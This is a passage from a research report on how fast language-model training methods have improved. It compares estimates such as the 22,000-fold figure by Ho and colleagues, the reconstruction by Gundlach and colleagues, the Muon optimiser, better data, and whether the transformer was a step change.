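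Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings with model size, and a full search at 1.2 billion parameters showed that the predicted settings were nearly optimal for AdamW. But if the predictions were less accurate for Muon, its gain would appear to shrink. Even small errors matter because, according to Qiu and colleagues, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute when the scaling exponent is 0.05.

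Other results support a constant gain but differ on its size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW in tests of models with 100 million to four billion parameters, a gain of 1.11 to 1.18. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds a gain of 1.55 and almost identical scaling exponents for the two optimisers, so Muon's loss curve would run parallel to AdamW's. Most of these estimates lie between 1.1 and 1.6, within the range of the older changes.

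Evidence from larger models makes it less likely that Muon's advantage disappears completely. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, eight billion of them active, and Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. These models were trained on far more text per active parameter than the case for which Wen and colleagues predicted a reversal, so the results don't directly contradict that prediction. Khona and colleagues give no single figure for the compute-equivalent gain. On benchmarks, their largest model averaged higher on coding with Muon than with AdamW (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

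Muon's advantage may also fade after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a narrower task. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that once the original training had used enough text, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. Larger models needed less text per parameter to reach that point.

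Despite these doubts, developers used Muon to train the large Chinese models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026).

### Training time and the nanoGPT speedrun

Muon's extra matrix multiplications take time, and the usual approximation of training compute, C ≈ 6ND, leaves them out. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models with 18 million and 34 million parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same amount of text, but AdamW had the lower average loss over the course of training when both ran for the same time.

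Muon processed text at 38% of AdamW's speed on the smaller model and 47% on the larger one. To match AdamW's training time, it would have had to reach the same loss with 2.7 times less text on the smaller model and 2.1 times less on the larger one. Few of the estimates above come close to that.

This is an unfavourable case for Muon, because Akhtar and colleagues used a basic version of the software on a single GPU and updated the model after every 4,096 tokens. With larger batches, the time taken by each update is spread over more text. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good software can keep the slowdown below 10%. A 1.4-fold saving in tokens would then be at least a 1.27-fold saving in time, while a 1.1-fold saving could disappear.

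Muon can also shorten training without reducing FLOP. Developers use larger batches to spread work over more chips, but AdamW makes poor use of very large batches. Khona and colleagues found that Muon made better use of them. Their 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, using batches twice as large.

Muon first became widely known through the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025, a more than 15-fold speed-up. Only part of this speed-up counts as a compute-equivalent gain. Some entries saved FLOP by reaching the target with less text, while others ran the same number of operations in less time by using faster code or less precise arithmetic. Contestants also tuned their methods for one small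 model and one target, so the speed-up may not carry over to larger models.

### Attention that saves time or memory

A GPU can calculate much faster than it can move data to and from its main memory. FlashAttention therefore computes attention in small blocks that fit into the chip's faster memory, which saves time but not FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues cite speed-ups of two to four times for attention itself. In their own tests, FlashAttention cut the training time of the smaller model from 106 to 83 minutes and that of the larger one from 484 to 320 minutes.

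Multi-query attention mainly helps after training. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. Ordinary attention stores a separate set for each head, which is one of several parallel copies of the attention calculation. Multi-query attention shares one set among all heads, so a model with 16 heads stores a sixteenth as much.

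In the original tests, which Sanderson and colleagues summarise, this change barely affected the training time per token, but it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Translation quality stayed about the same, although the model was slightly worse at predicting text.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek used in its V3 model, also reduces this storage. It stores a compressed list of numbers for each token, from which the model can recover separate keys and values for every head. Sanderson and colleagues list it among the methods that probably contributed to V3's performance, but they don't estimate its gain separately.

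## Whether the separate gains add up to the measured total

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate innovations and got a total of about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total of about 22,000-fold from published language models. The 6.5-fold gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either total. For models trained with very little compute, the separate gains multiply to less than 100-fold.

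### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues gathered test results for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023, mostly from other researchers' papers. The tests used two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and an older text collection called Penn Treebank. About 231 models had enough information to be usable, and the main analysis included at most three models from any one paper.

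Their formula lets the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow at separate yearly rates. The published constants show roughly how the halving time of about eight months arises:

1. Better methods shrink the part of the loss due to network size by about 0.4% a year. Adding 6% more parameters would do the same.
2. They shrink the part due to limited data by about 3.5% a year. That takes 2.46 times as much data, because this part of the loss falls very slowly as data grows.
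3. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so effective compute grows by 1.06 × 2.46, or 2.6 times a year. It doubles every 8.7 months, close to the published median of 8.4.

Almost all the estimated progress is therefore in the use of data. But neither yearly rate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Fits with a high rate for data tend to have a low rate for parameters, so only the combined rate is reasonably well determined. Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the progress to parameters.

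Other reasonable choices gave similar medians but wider intervals. The ten formulas that best predicted held-out results had a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes through the training text and dropped models whose number of passes they didn't know, the median fell to 3.5 months. They also tracked the compute needed to match particular models, which gave halving times of 15 months for Megatron-LM, six for GPT-2 and seven for Gopher.

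The total of 22,000 comes from extending the trend over the period from 2014 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues call a naive extrapolation. Over nine years, small differences in the rate change the total a lot. At 8.4 months per halving, the total is only 7,400.

### The smooth trend is an assumption

The main formula allows only one constant rate of progress, so it would produce a smooth exponential even if the real gains had come in a few large jumps. Ho and colleagues tested several alternatives by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others:

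| Formula | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| Constant yearly progress (main formula) | 0.0486 |
| Constant progress, and scaling exponents that change over time | 0.0486 |
| Constant progress, and separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 |
| Changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No progress in methods | 0.0631 |

A model in which only the exponents changed over time predicted no better than one that assumed no progress, and adding changing exponents to the constant trend didn't improve its predictions. Ho and colleagues concluded that progress through changing exponents had been negligible.

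That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Two of these formulas let the exponents change over time for every type of network, whereas the proposed change in slope came from a single switch of architecture. Giving transformers their own exponents is a closer test, and it did only slightly worse than the main formula. The data also don't distinguish well between the formulas. The main formula explains about 91% of the variation in held-out results, and the errors in the table imply that a formula that leaves out progress in methods would still explain about 88%.

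Ho and colleagues also let the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was marginal for most cutoff years and pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They therefore saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though the test had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

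### Multiplying the separate gains

Gundlach and colleagues built their total from the gains described in earlier sections, with the LSTM's scaling law extended to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early-style transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
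| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The factor of 2.6 probably comes from multiplying the later refinements' combined gain of 1.33 by the assumed gain of two from mixture-of-experts, which gives 2.66.

Earlier versions of the paper gave other figures, including a total of 6,930, and commentaries written before the revision still use them. Epoch AI, for instance, quotes growth of 2.23 times a year, which compounds to roughly that total over 11 years, while the latest version gives 2.1. Epoch AI also quotes a gain of over 20,000, but for a larger budget of 10²³ FLOP.

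The 6.5-fold gap depends on choices that have little to do with missing innovations. Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000 figure as covering 2012 to 2023, although Ho and colleagues start in 2014. An eight-month halving time over the full 11 years would give 93,000. The reconstructed total is just as sensitive to such choices. The ablations gave two estimates for the later refinements, and the total uses the lower one. The comparison between the transformer and the LSTM also appears to hold the transformer's compute fixed. Every row of the next table except the first is calculated from the published figures.

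| Choice | Measured total | Reconstructed total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 22,000 | 3,360 | 6.5 |
| Halving every 8.4 months for nine years | 7,400 | 3,360 | 2.2 |
| Halving every eight months for 11 years | 93,000 | 3,360 | 28 |
| Gain of 2.7 from later refinements instead of 1.33 | 22,000 | 6,800 | 3.2 |
| LSTM's compute held fixed | 22,000 | 600 | 37 |

The statistical uncertainty is larger still. Over nine years, the 95% interval for the main trend runs from a 190-fold gain to a 17-million-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues ran two sensitivity tests on their own total, and the narrower range was 485 to 35,860. The two totals are therefore compatible, but this only weakly supports either one, because a very wide range of other totals would also have been compatible.

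The disagreement is clearer at small scale. For models that reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer around 10¹⁵ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold over the LSTM. They then multiplied this by generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better tokenizers (1.6-fold), which brought the total to about 76-fold. The figure of 22,000 is 290 times as large. They suggest that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

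Ho and colleagues had similarly warned that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

### Progress measured against two reference algorithms

If gains grow with compute, even the yearly rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods and differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year.

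The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, or 11-fold over five years. Their gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of two throughout, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

The 63% comes from the difference in slope between LSTMs and modern transformers. With the published exponents, 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, the gain rises by 48% when the LSTM's compute grows 4.1-fold and by 73% when the transformer's does. The 0% is based on assuming that mixture-of-experts gives the same gain at every scale. If that gain grew according to Tian and colleagues' formula for a model with 3.1% of its experts active, the rate would be about 15% a year.

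In a 2026 blog post, Byrnes (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*) argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets. This would show up in a fit that ignores scale as a tenfold improvement in methods, or 39% a year, even if developers had changed nothing since 2018.

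Anyone who would otherwise use an LSTM gets the saving in this example, but it is little help in predicting how fast a developer who already uses transformers will improve. How much of the historical trend the saving explains depends on whether the difference in slope continues at large compute budgets, which nobody has tested for classic LSTMs.

### Better training data

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better data, and the reconstructed total excludes data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of the measured improvement comes from data. According to Epoch AI's summary of the argument, developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Surge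 AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce especially large savings. DistilBERT, which learned from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. This saving of more than 30-fold excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also can't explain how the largest models improve if there is no larger model to learn from.

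Millidge's argument applies better to recent benchmark scores than to the 22,000 figure. Training on text aimed at exam questions or programming may do little to help a model predict Wikipedia articles. Byrnes similarly suggests that paid expert data mainly improves benchmarks and practical applications.

Training data that resembles the test text can still have a large effect on WikiText results. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without increasing the total amount of data, lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 8.27 to 5.59. In their fit, a year of progress in methods lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change in data had the same effect as nearly four years of such progress. They expect the effect of such data to be confined to a few models in their sample.

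For general web text, the best comparison that Gundlach and colleagues found is *DataComp-LM* (2024), by Jeffrey Li and colleagues. Its new dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another at budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. A threefold gain from data would reduce the 6.5-fold gap to 2.2-fold. Newer datasets could matter more. Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

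Data may also contribute more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues mention a 2022 result in which a good enough method of discarding uninformative examples made the loss fall faster than a power law. If ordinary filtering has even a weak effect of this kind, the gain measured at 10²⁰ FLOP would be smaller than the gain for the largest models.

### Tokenizers and longer texts

A better tokenizer could add a factor of up to 1.68, because a 2024 study found, according to Gundlach and colleagues, that inefficient tokenization can raise training costs by 68%. Together with a threefold gain from data, this would leave only a factor of 1.3 unexplained. But Byrnes objects that the 68% seems to come from using a tokenizer built for English on multilingual text, a mistake that few developers would make. He thinks the tokenizers in use have changed little since before the transformer.

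Tokenizers may also have distorted the 22,000 figure without saving any compute. Loss per token depends on how a program divides the text, so scores from different tokenizers aren't strictly comparable. Ho and colleagues cite a case where switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. They warn that such a switch could exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models. However, when they added a term for vocabulary size to their formula, the halving time barely changed, at 8.0 months.

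Longer contexts are another possible source of progress. The reconstruction uses training sequences of 128 tokens, so it leaves out most of the gain from seeing more preceding text. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress. Developers needed new methods to make long contexts practical, so at least some of this gain belongs in the total.

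### Selection bias

The gap could also exist because 22,000 is too high. The formula behind it treats all developers as having equally good methods at a given date. In *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that differences between developers can bias the result. Epoch AI notes that the bias could go in either direction.

For example, suppose two developers train models in the same year, one with 10²² FLOP and the other with 10²³. If their methods are equally efficient, the difference in loss shows the effect of using ten times the compute. But if the smaller developer's methods are 3.2 times as efficient, perhaps because small models attract notice only when they do unusually well, the two models differ only 3.2-fold in effective compute. The fit then underestimates the effect of compute.

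This makes later improvements in methods look too large when researchers convert them into compute. A real threefold saving would appear as ninefold. If the larger developer's methods were instead 3.2 times better, the same saving would appear as only about twofold.

Estimates of how large the bias might be are hard to compare. Gundlach and colleagues write that correcting it may reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. If that means dividing the total gain by ten, the result would be 2,200, which is less than the reconstruction. Epoch AI writes that the growth rate might be up to nine times slower. If that means dividing the exponential rate by nine, the gain between 2014 and 2023 would be only about threefold. That is hard to reconcile with the direct experiments, in which the transformer and its refinements saved more than that even at tiny compute budgets.

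### The cost of matching GPT-2

Directly comparing the training costs of two models avoids the statistical problems. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips, at a cost of about $43,000. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy's training program nanochat produced a model with the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months on average.

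This seems to confirm the eight-month trend, but it measures dollars. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Saves training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Yes |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 | No |
| Better data | 8 | Yes |

On these figures, the saving in FLOP is 5 × 8, or 40-fold, a halving time of about 16 months. An eight-month halving time would have produced a saving of about 1,400-fold. GPT-2 was already a transformer and nanochat's model is small, so the slower rate fits the view that much of the historical trend came from the switch away from LSTMs and from growing budgets.

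Byrnes's breakdown is only a rough check. He says he is no expert on the topic and did not examine the numbers closely, and he offers the factors as one plausible way to reach 600. GPT-2 took 5,376 chip-hours to train and nanochat took 24, a ratio of 224. Nanochat's chips are faster, so better algorithms, code and data together must account for less than 224. Byrnes's figures for them multiply to 100, which is within that limit.

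The factor of eight for data is the least certain. It depends on the difference between GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI collected from pages linked on Reddit, and the carefully selected educational text used to train nanochat. Educational text should help especially with knowledge questions, so the factor would probably be smaller on a test that only measures text prediction.

### Newer estimates of the yearly rate

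Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly use benchmark scores, and many are higher than the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers on the 2024 fit, collected several of them in a 2026 Epoch AI article that also gives his own best guess. The collected estimates include one by Aaron Scher (2025), one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and three from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and other colleagues.

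| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Stages of training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) | Pre-training only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2–40 (95%) | Mostly pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6 | 2–50 (95% intervals across model families) | Mostly pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, simple regression | 20 | 7–40 (95%) | Mostly pre-training |
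| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct comparisons | 10 | 2–400 (spread of estimates) | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher, median of results | 16 | | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | Mostly pre-training |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | All training |

Epoch AI recalculated the range for the 2024 fit with updated data, so it is wider than the original range, which was equivalent to about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

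Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length. The estimates marked "mostly pre-training" include some gains from post-training, but developers rarely publish how much compute that stage used. If a model's score benefits from post-training but the compute total leaves that stage out, the training method looks more efficient than it is.

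Comparisons between individual models can give absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year. In a more plausible example, also from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on the MMLU exam questions, which implies a two- to fivefold gain per year.

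*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* separates improvements shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular developers. It uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The shared improvement was 7.5-fold between the first year of the sample and the last nine months. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly gain is about 3.5-fold. The published standard error for the last period implies a range of roughly 2 to 5.5 times a year, before allowing for uncertainty in the effect of compute.

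In the regression, the whole gain within that window appears between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024. The third period is no better than the second. Among the ten major developers, the shared gain was about 2.2-fold and was not statistically significant. With so few periods and such wide error margins, this could be chance.

The same data give much larger figures for the smallest model to reach a fixed score. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when the researchers included small ones. These figures cover only the most efficient models, so they reflect luck and the methods of particular developers as well as shared progress. Compute mattered far more at the top of the range, where it accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last.

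Reasoning models add a gain that most of these estimates miss or capture only in part. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models matched conventional models with about ten times the training compute on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on competition mathematics. This is a gain from one change in post-training, not a yearly rate, and Gundlach and colleagues note that it comes with much higher inference costs. Ho's guess of ten times a year already covers post-training, so multiplying the two figures would count some of the same progress twice.

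Ho's guess of a tenfold gain each year is also hard to extend into the past. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would imply a million-fold gain, which Epoch AI finds difficult to explain by the differences between the two models' designs. Better data and gains that grow with scale could account for part of it. Progress may also have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, in which case the tenfold rate would apply only to the last few years.

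## Step changes or increments: the cases compared

The transformer has the largest estimated gain of any single innovation on record, but whether it was a step change depends on the test used. The table compares it with the other cases. The last column is approximate because there is no agreed starting date for wide use.

| Innovation | Estimated gain | Scale of the measurement | Kind of evidence | Grows with compute? | Years from publication to wide use |
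|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images | No compute figure (16.4% error against 26.2%) | 1.2 million photographs | Contest results | Probably | 23, from LeCun's 1989 network |
| Deep networks for speech | About 6.5 times the data | 309 hours of audio | Published comparison | Probably | About 20, from networks with one intermediate layer |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 44 (many changes together) | AlexNet's accuracy | Retrained networks | Unclear | |
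| Residual connections | Over 3 | 34-layer network | Controlled experiment | Grows with depth | About 2 |
| Transformer | 7–352, or 3,600 by one calculation | 10¹⁵ FLOP in experiments, up to 10²⁵ in fits | Fits, published costs, small experiments | Yes, in the experiments | About 2 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2–4 in practice, 11 against Kaplan's exact rule | 10²²–10²⁴ FLOP | Calculation | Yes | About 1 |
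| Mixture-of-experts | 1.4–20 | 10²⁰–10²² FLOP | Experiments and fits | Yes, slowly | 8 |
| Small changes to the transformer | 1.0–1.9 each | About 10¹⁵ FLOP | Ablations | Little sign of it | 2–4 |
| Muon | 1.1–1.6 | 0.1–4 billion parameters | Tuned comparisons | Disputed, may shrink | 1–2 |

The small changes produced some of the smallest compute savings, but the evidence for them is the cleanest. The transformer's 352-fold figure, by contrast, is extrapolated a long way from very small models.

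### Jumps measured in years of progress

AI Impacts put AlexNet three to six years ahead of its trend, short of the ten years it requires for a substantial discontinuity. The same test can be applied to a gain in compute by multiplying the number of doublings in the gain by the trend's doubling time, which gives the equivalent years of progress. The figures in this part are calculated this way and treat each gain as arriving all at once.

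Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of eight months. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets equals 4.2 years of progress, and a threefold gain equals about one year. Ho and colleagues made the same conversion with their own lower figure for the transformer, 7.2-fold, and got nearly two years.

On this trend, a ten-year jump would need 15 doublings, or a 33,000-fold gain, which is more than their 22,000-fold total for all methods. So the negative result is weak evidence about the transformer, because hardly anything could pass the test in a field that improves this fast.

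The trend is also a poor baseline for the test, which is supposed to use a trend from before the jump. Ho and colleagues fitted it to models from both before and after 2017, so the transformer itself may account for part of the trend's steepness.

One way around this is to exclude the large innovations. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that core methods other than the transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of three for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes, and two for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. At 30% a year, the 77-fold gain equals about 17 years of progress, and a 14-fold gain is enough for a ten-year jump.

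The reconstructed total from Gundlach and colleagues gives two more trends, one without the transformer and one without either large innovation.

| Trend | Gain per year | Years for a 2-fold gain | Years for a 3-fold gain | Years for a 77-fold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, doubling every eight months | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 33,000 |
| Image classifiers, doubling every 16 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 180 |
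| Byrnes's estimate since 2018 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 17 | 14 |
| Reconstructed total without the transformer | 1.23 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 21 | 7.8 |
| The same, also without the Chinchilla rule | 1.09 | 8.0 | 13 | 50 | 2.4 |

The same 77-fold gain equals between four and 50 years of progress, less than the 100 years that would make it a large discontinuity. The last row is probably too strict a test of whether progress was smooth. It leaves out better data and other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not count, and by its standard even the 3.7-fold saving from the Chinchilla rule would be a 15-year jump.

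Which row to use depends on how fast language models were improving before 2017, which nobody knows. Ho and colleagues' fit without transformers was too noisy to help, though its central estimate of 8.8 months in the first version of their paper would make the transformer a jump of less than five years' progress. Byrnes's rate describes the years after the transformer appeared, so it applies to the earlier period only if smaller improvements came at about the same pace in both.

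The result depends just as much on the size of the gain. At 30% a year, the 7.2-fold estimate equals 7.5 years of progress, while the 20- to 50-fold estimates from translation equal 11 to 15. Removing the 7.2-fold gain from the 22,000-fold total only lengthens the doubling time from 7.5 to 9.3 months, which makes the transformer a jump of 2.2 years. With the numbers from Gundlach and colleagues throughout, the jump is 21 years. Removing the jump from the trend therefore changes the conclusion only for someone who already thinks the transformer supplied much of the total gain.

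### How much of the total a few changes supplied

An innovation's share of the total gain can be calculated without comparing it to an earlier trend. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and the Chinchilla rule for 16%. They conclude that progress was less steady than a smooth exponential suggests, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

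These shares are more robust than the total. In the conference abstract, Gundlach and colleagues reported a total about twice as large, but the share from scale-dependent innovations was still close to 90%. When they varied the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers by 25%, the two large innovations still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain.

A reconstruction divides the total gain only among the innovations it includes, so it might overstate the role of the famous ones. Even if small, unlisted improvements made up the whole gap between 3,360 and 22,000, the two large innovations would still account for about 72% of the total, and the transformer alone for 59% (arithmetic). Adding the missing small improvements would therefore not overturn the result, but a smaller gain from the transformer would. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's share at about 20%, and their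 interval for its gain implies a share between 12% and 38%.

Forethought uses an earlier version of the reconstruction to estimate how much methods would have improved if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Between 2017 and 2025, they would have improved 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the transformer. With only the 2.6-fold gain from later refinements and mixture-of-experts, efficiency would have doubled about every six years (calculated from these figures).

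An innovation can account for a large share of the efficiency gain without accounting for a large share of the improvement in performance, because compute grew as well. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another among its sources. Better methods and data accounted for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 21% from that LSTM to a 2018 transformer, and 7% from that transformer to GPT-3. The other 79% of the improvement from the LSTM to the 2018 transformer came from a larger network. As with the image classifiers, these shares can't isolate the effect of a single invention, but they suggest that developers got most of the improvement in those years by building bigger models.

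### Many multipliers of different sizes

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a steadier flow of improvements. Amodei writes that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. These often cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by about two, and occasionally by about ten. He guesses that together they cut it by a factor of about four each year.

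He doesn't say how often improvements of each size occur, which determines whether the large ones account for most of the progress. About 13 improvements of 1.2x equal one of 10x. A company that found four 1.2x improvements and one 2x improvement in the same year would reach a factor of 4.1 without any large discovery. At a rate of 4x per year, a 10x improvement equals only 20 months of progress, and a ten-year jump would need a factor of about a million (all figures calculated here).

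The ablations support the lower part of this distribution. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and a few came close to a factor of two. Among changes to the architecture, the transformer is the clearest candidate for a factor of ten or more, and mixture-of-experts is a possible second. But Amodei's multipliers aren't all compute-equivalent gains, because he includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware.

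Byrnes suspects that some of this progress is counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company could record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, although an outsider would see only more chips running at the original efficiency. Byrnes thinks this kind of engineering might give a 20-fold gain over a careless first version and perhaps a threefold gain over a version some months old. These gains cannot continue indefinitely, because no chip can exceed 100% of its theoretical speed.

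Byrnes takes Amodei's claim to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, far above his own tenfold estimate for core methods. Some of the difference could come from data and longer contexts, which he counts separately. He admits he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has seen results that Anthropic does not publish. But Amodei's figures are still a guess that outsiders can't check, and he had a reason to present progress as regular, because he was arguing that a Chinese competitor had not made a breakthrough.

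DeepSeek's V3 model came close to leading American models on some tasks at a much lower training cost. Amodei argued that a model could cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still be on trend. A factor of four would come from a year of ordinary progress, and a factor of two from V3 being somewhat worse than those models. A low training cost can therefore look like a step change to people who compare it with the previous year's costs.

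Amodei distinguishes these multipliers from changes in what developers scale up. In 2024, companies began to scale up post-training for reasoning. They had spent so little on it before that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A new stage like this can suddenly raise benchmark scores without making pre-training more efficient, so the tests above would miss it.

### One discovery that keeps paying

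A change in slope can look like a step or a steady trend, depending on when it is measured. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the early-style transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets to 352-fold at 2023 budgets, which is growth of 29% a year without another change of architecture. By coincidence, this is almost the rate that Byrnes allows for all other improvements in core methods since 2018. Calculated from these figures on a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the 352-fold gain came with the switch to the transformer and the rest came as budgets grew.

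The size of the step also depends on when the discovery happens, and the same method would look like a more dramatic breakthrough if it were found later. If researchers had found the transformer only in 2023, they would have gained a factor of 352 at once. At 30% a year, that equals 22 years of progress instead of 17 (arithmetic). Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had found the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then stand out, because it might still be 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one.

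Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek's work. It attributes the company's results to latent attention, mixture-of-experts and lower-precision arithmetic, and finds that DeepSeek's most useful innovations were those that work best at scale. However, the gain from mixture-of-experts is mostly a constant factor, which changes little with scale.

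Growing compute budgets can't explain all recent progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A steeper slope produces no further gains if compute stays the same. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains the improvement, although better data could also change the slope.

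### Algorithms outside machine learning

Other areas of computing have a longer record of improvements, and many of their gains can be calculated exactly. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if its worst-case number of operations grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier methods.

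By this definition, the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Nearly half the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent improvements" with the smooth progress of computer hardware.

One of their examples is the maximum-subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method from 1977 takes about n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Researchers soon reduced this to n², then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. The sizes of the steps are easy to calculate:

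| Improvement | Gain for 1,000 numbers | Gain for a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| n³ to n² | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| n² to n log n | 100 | 50,000 |
| n log n to n | 10 | 20 |

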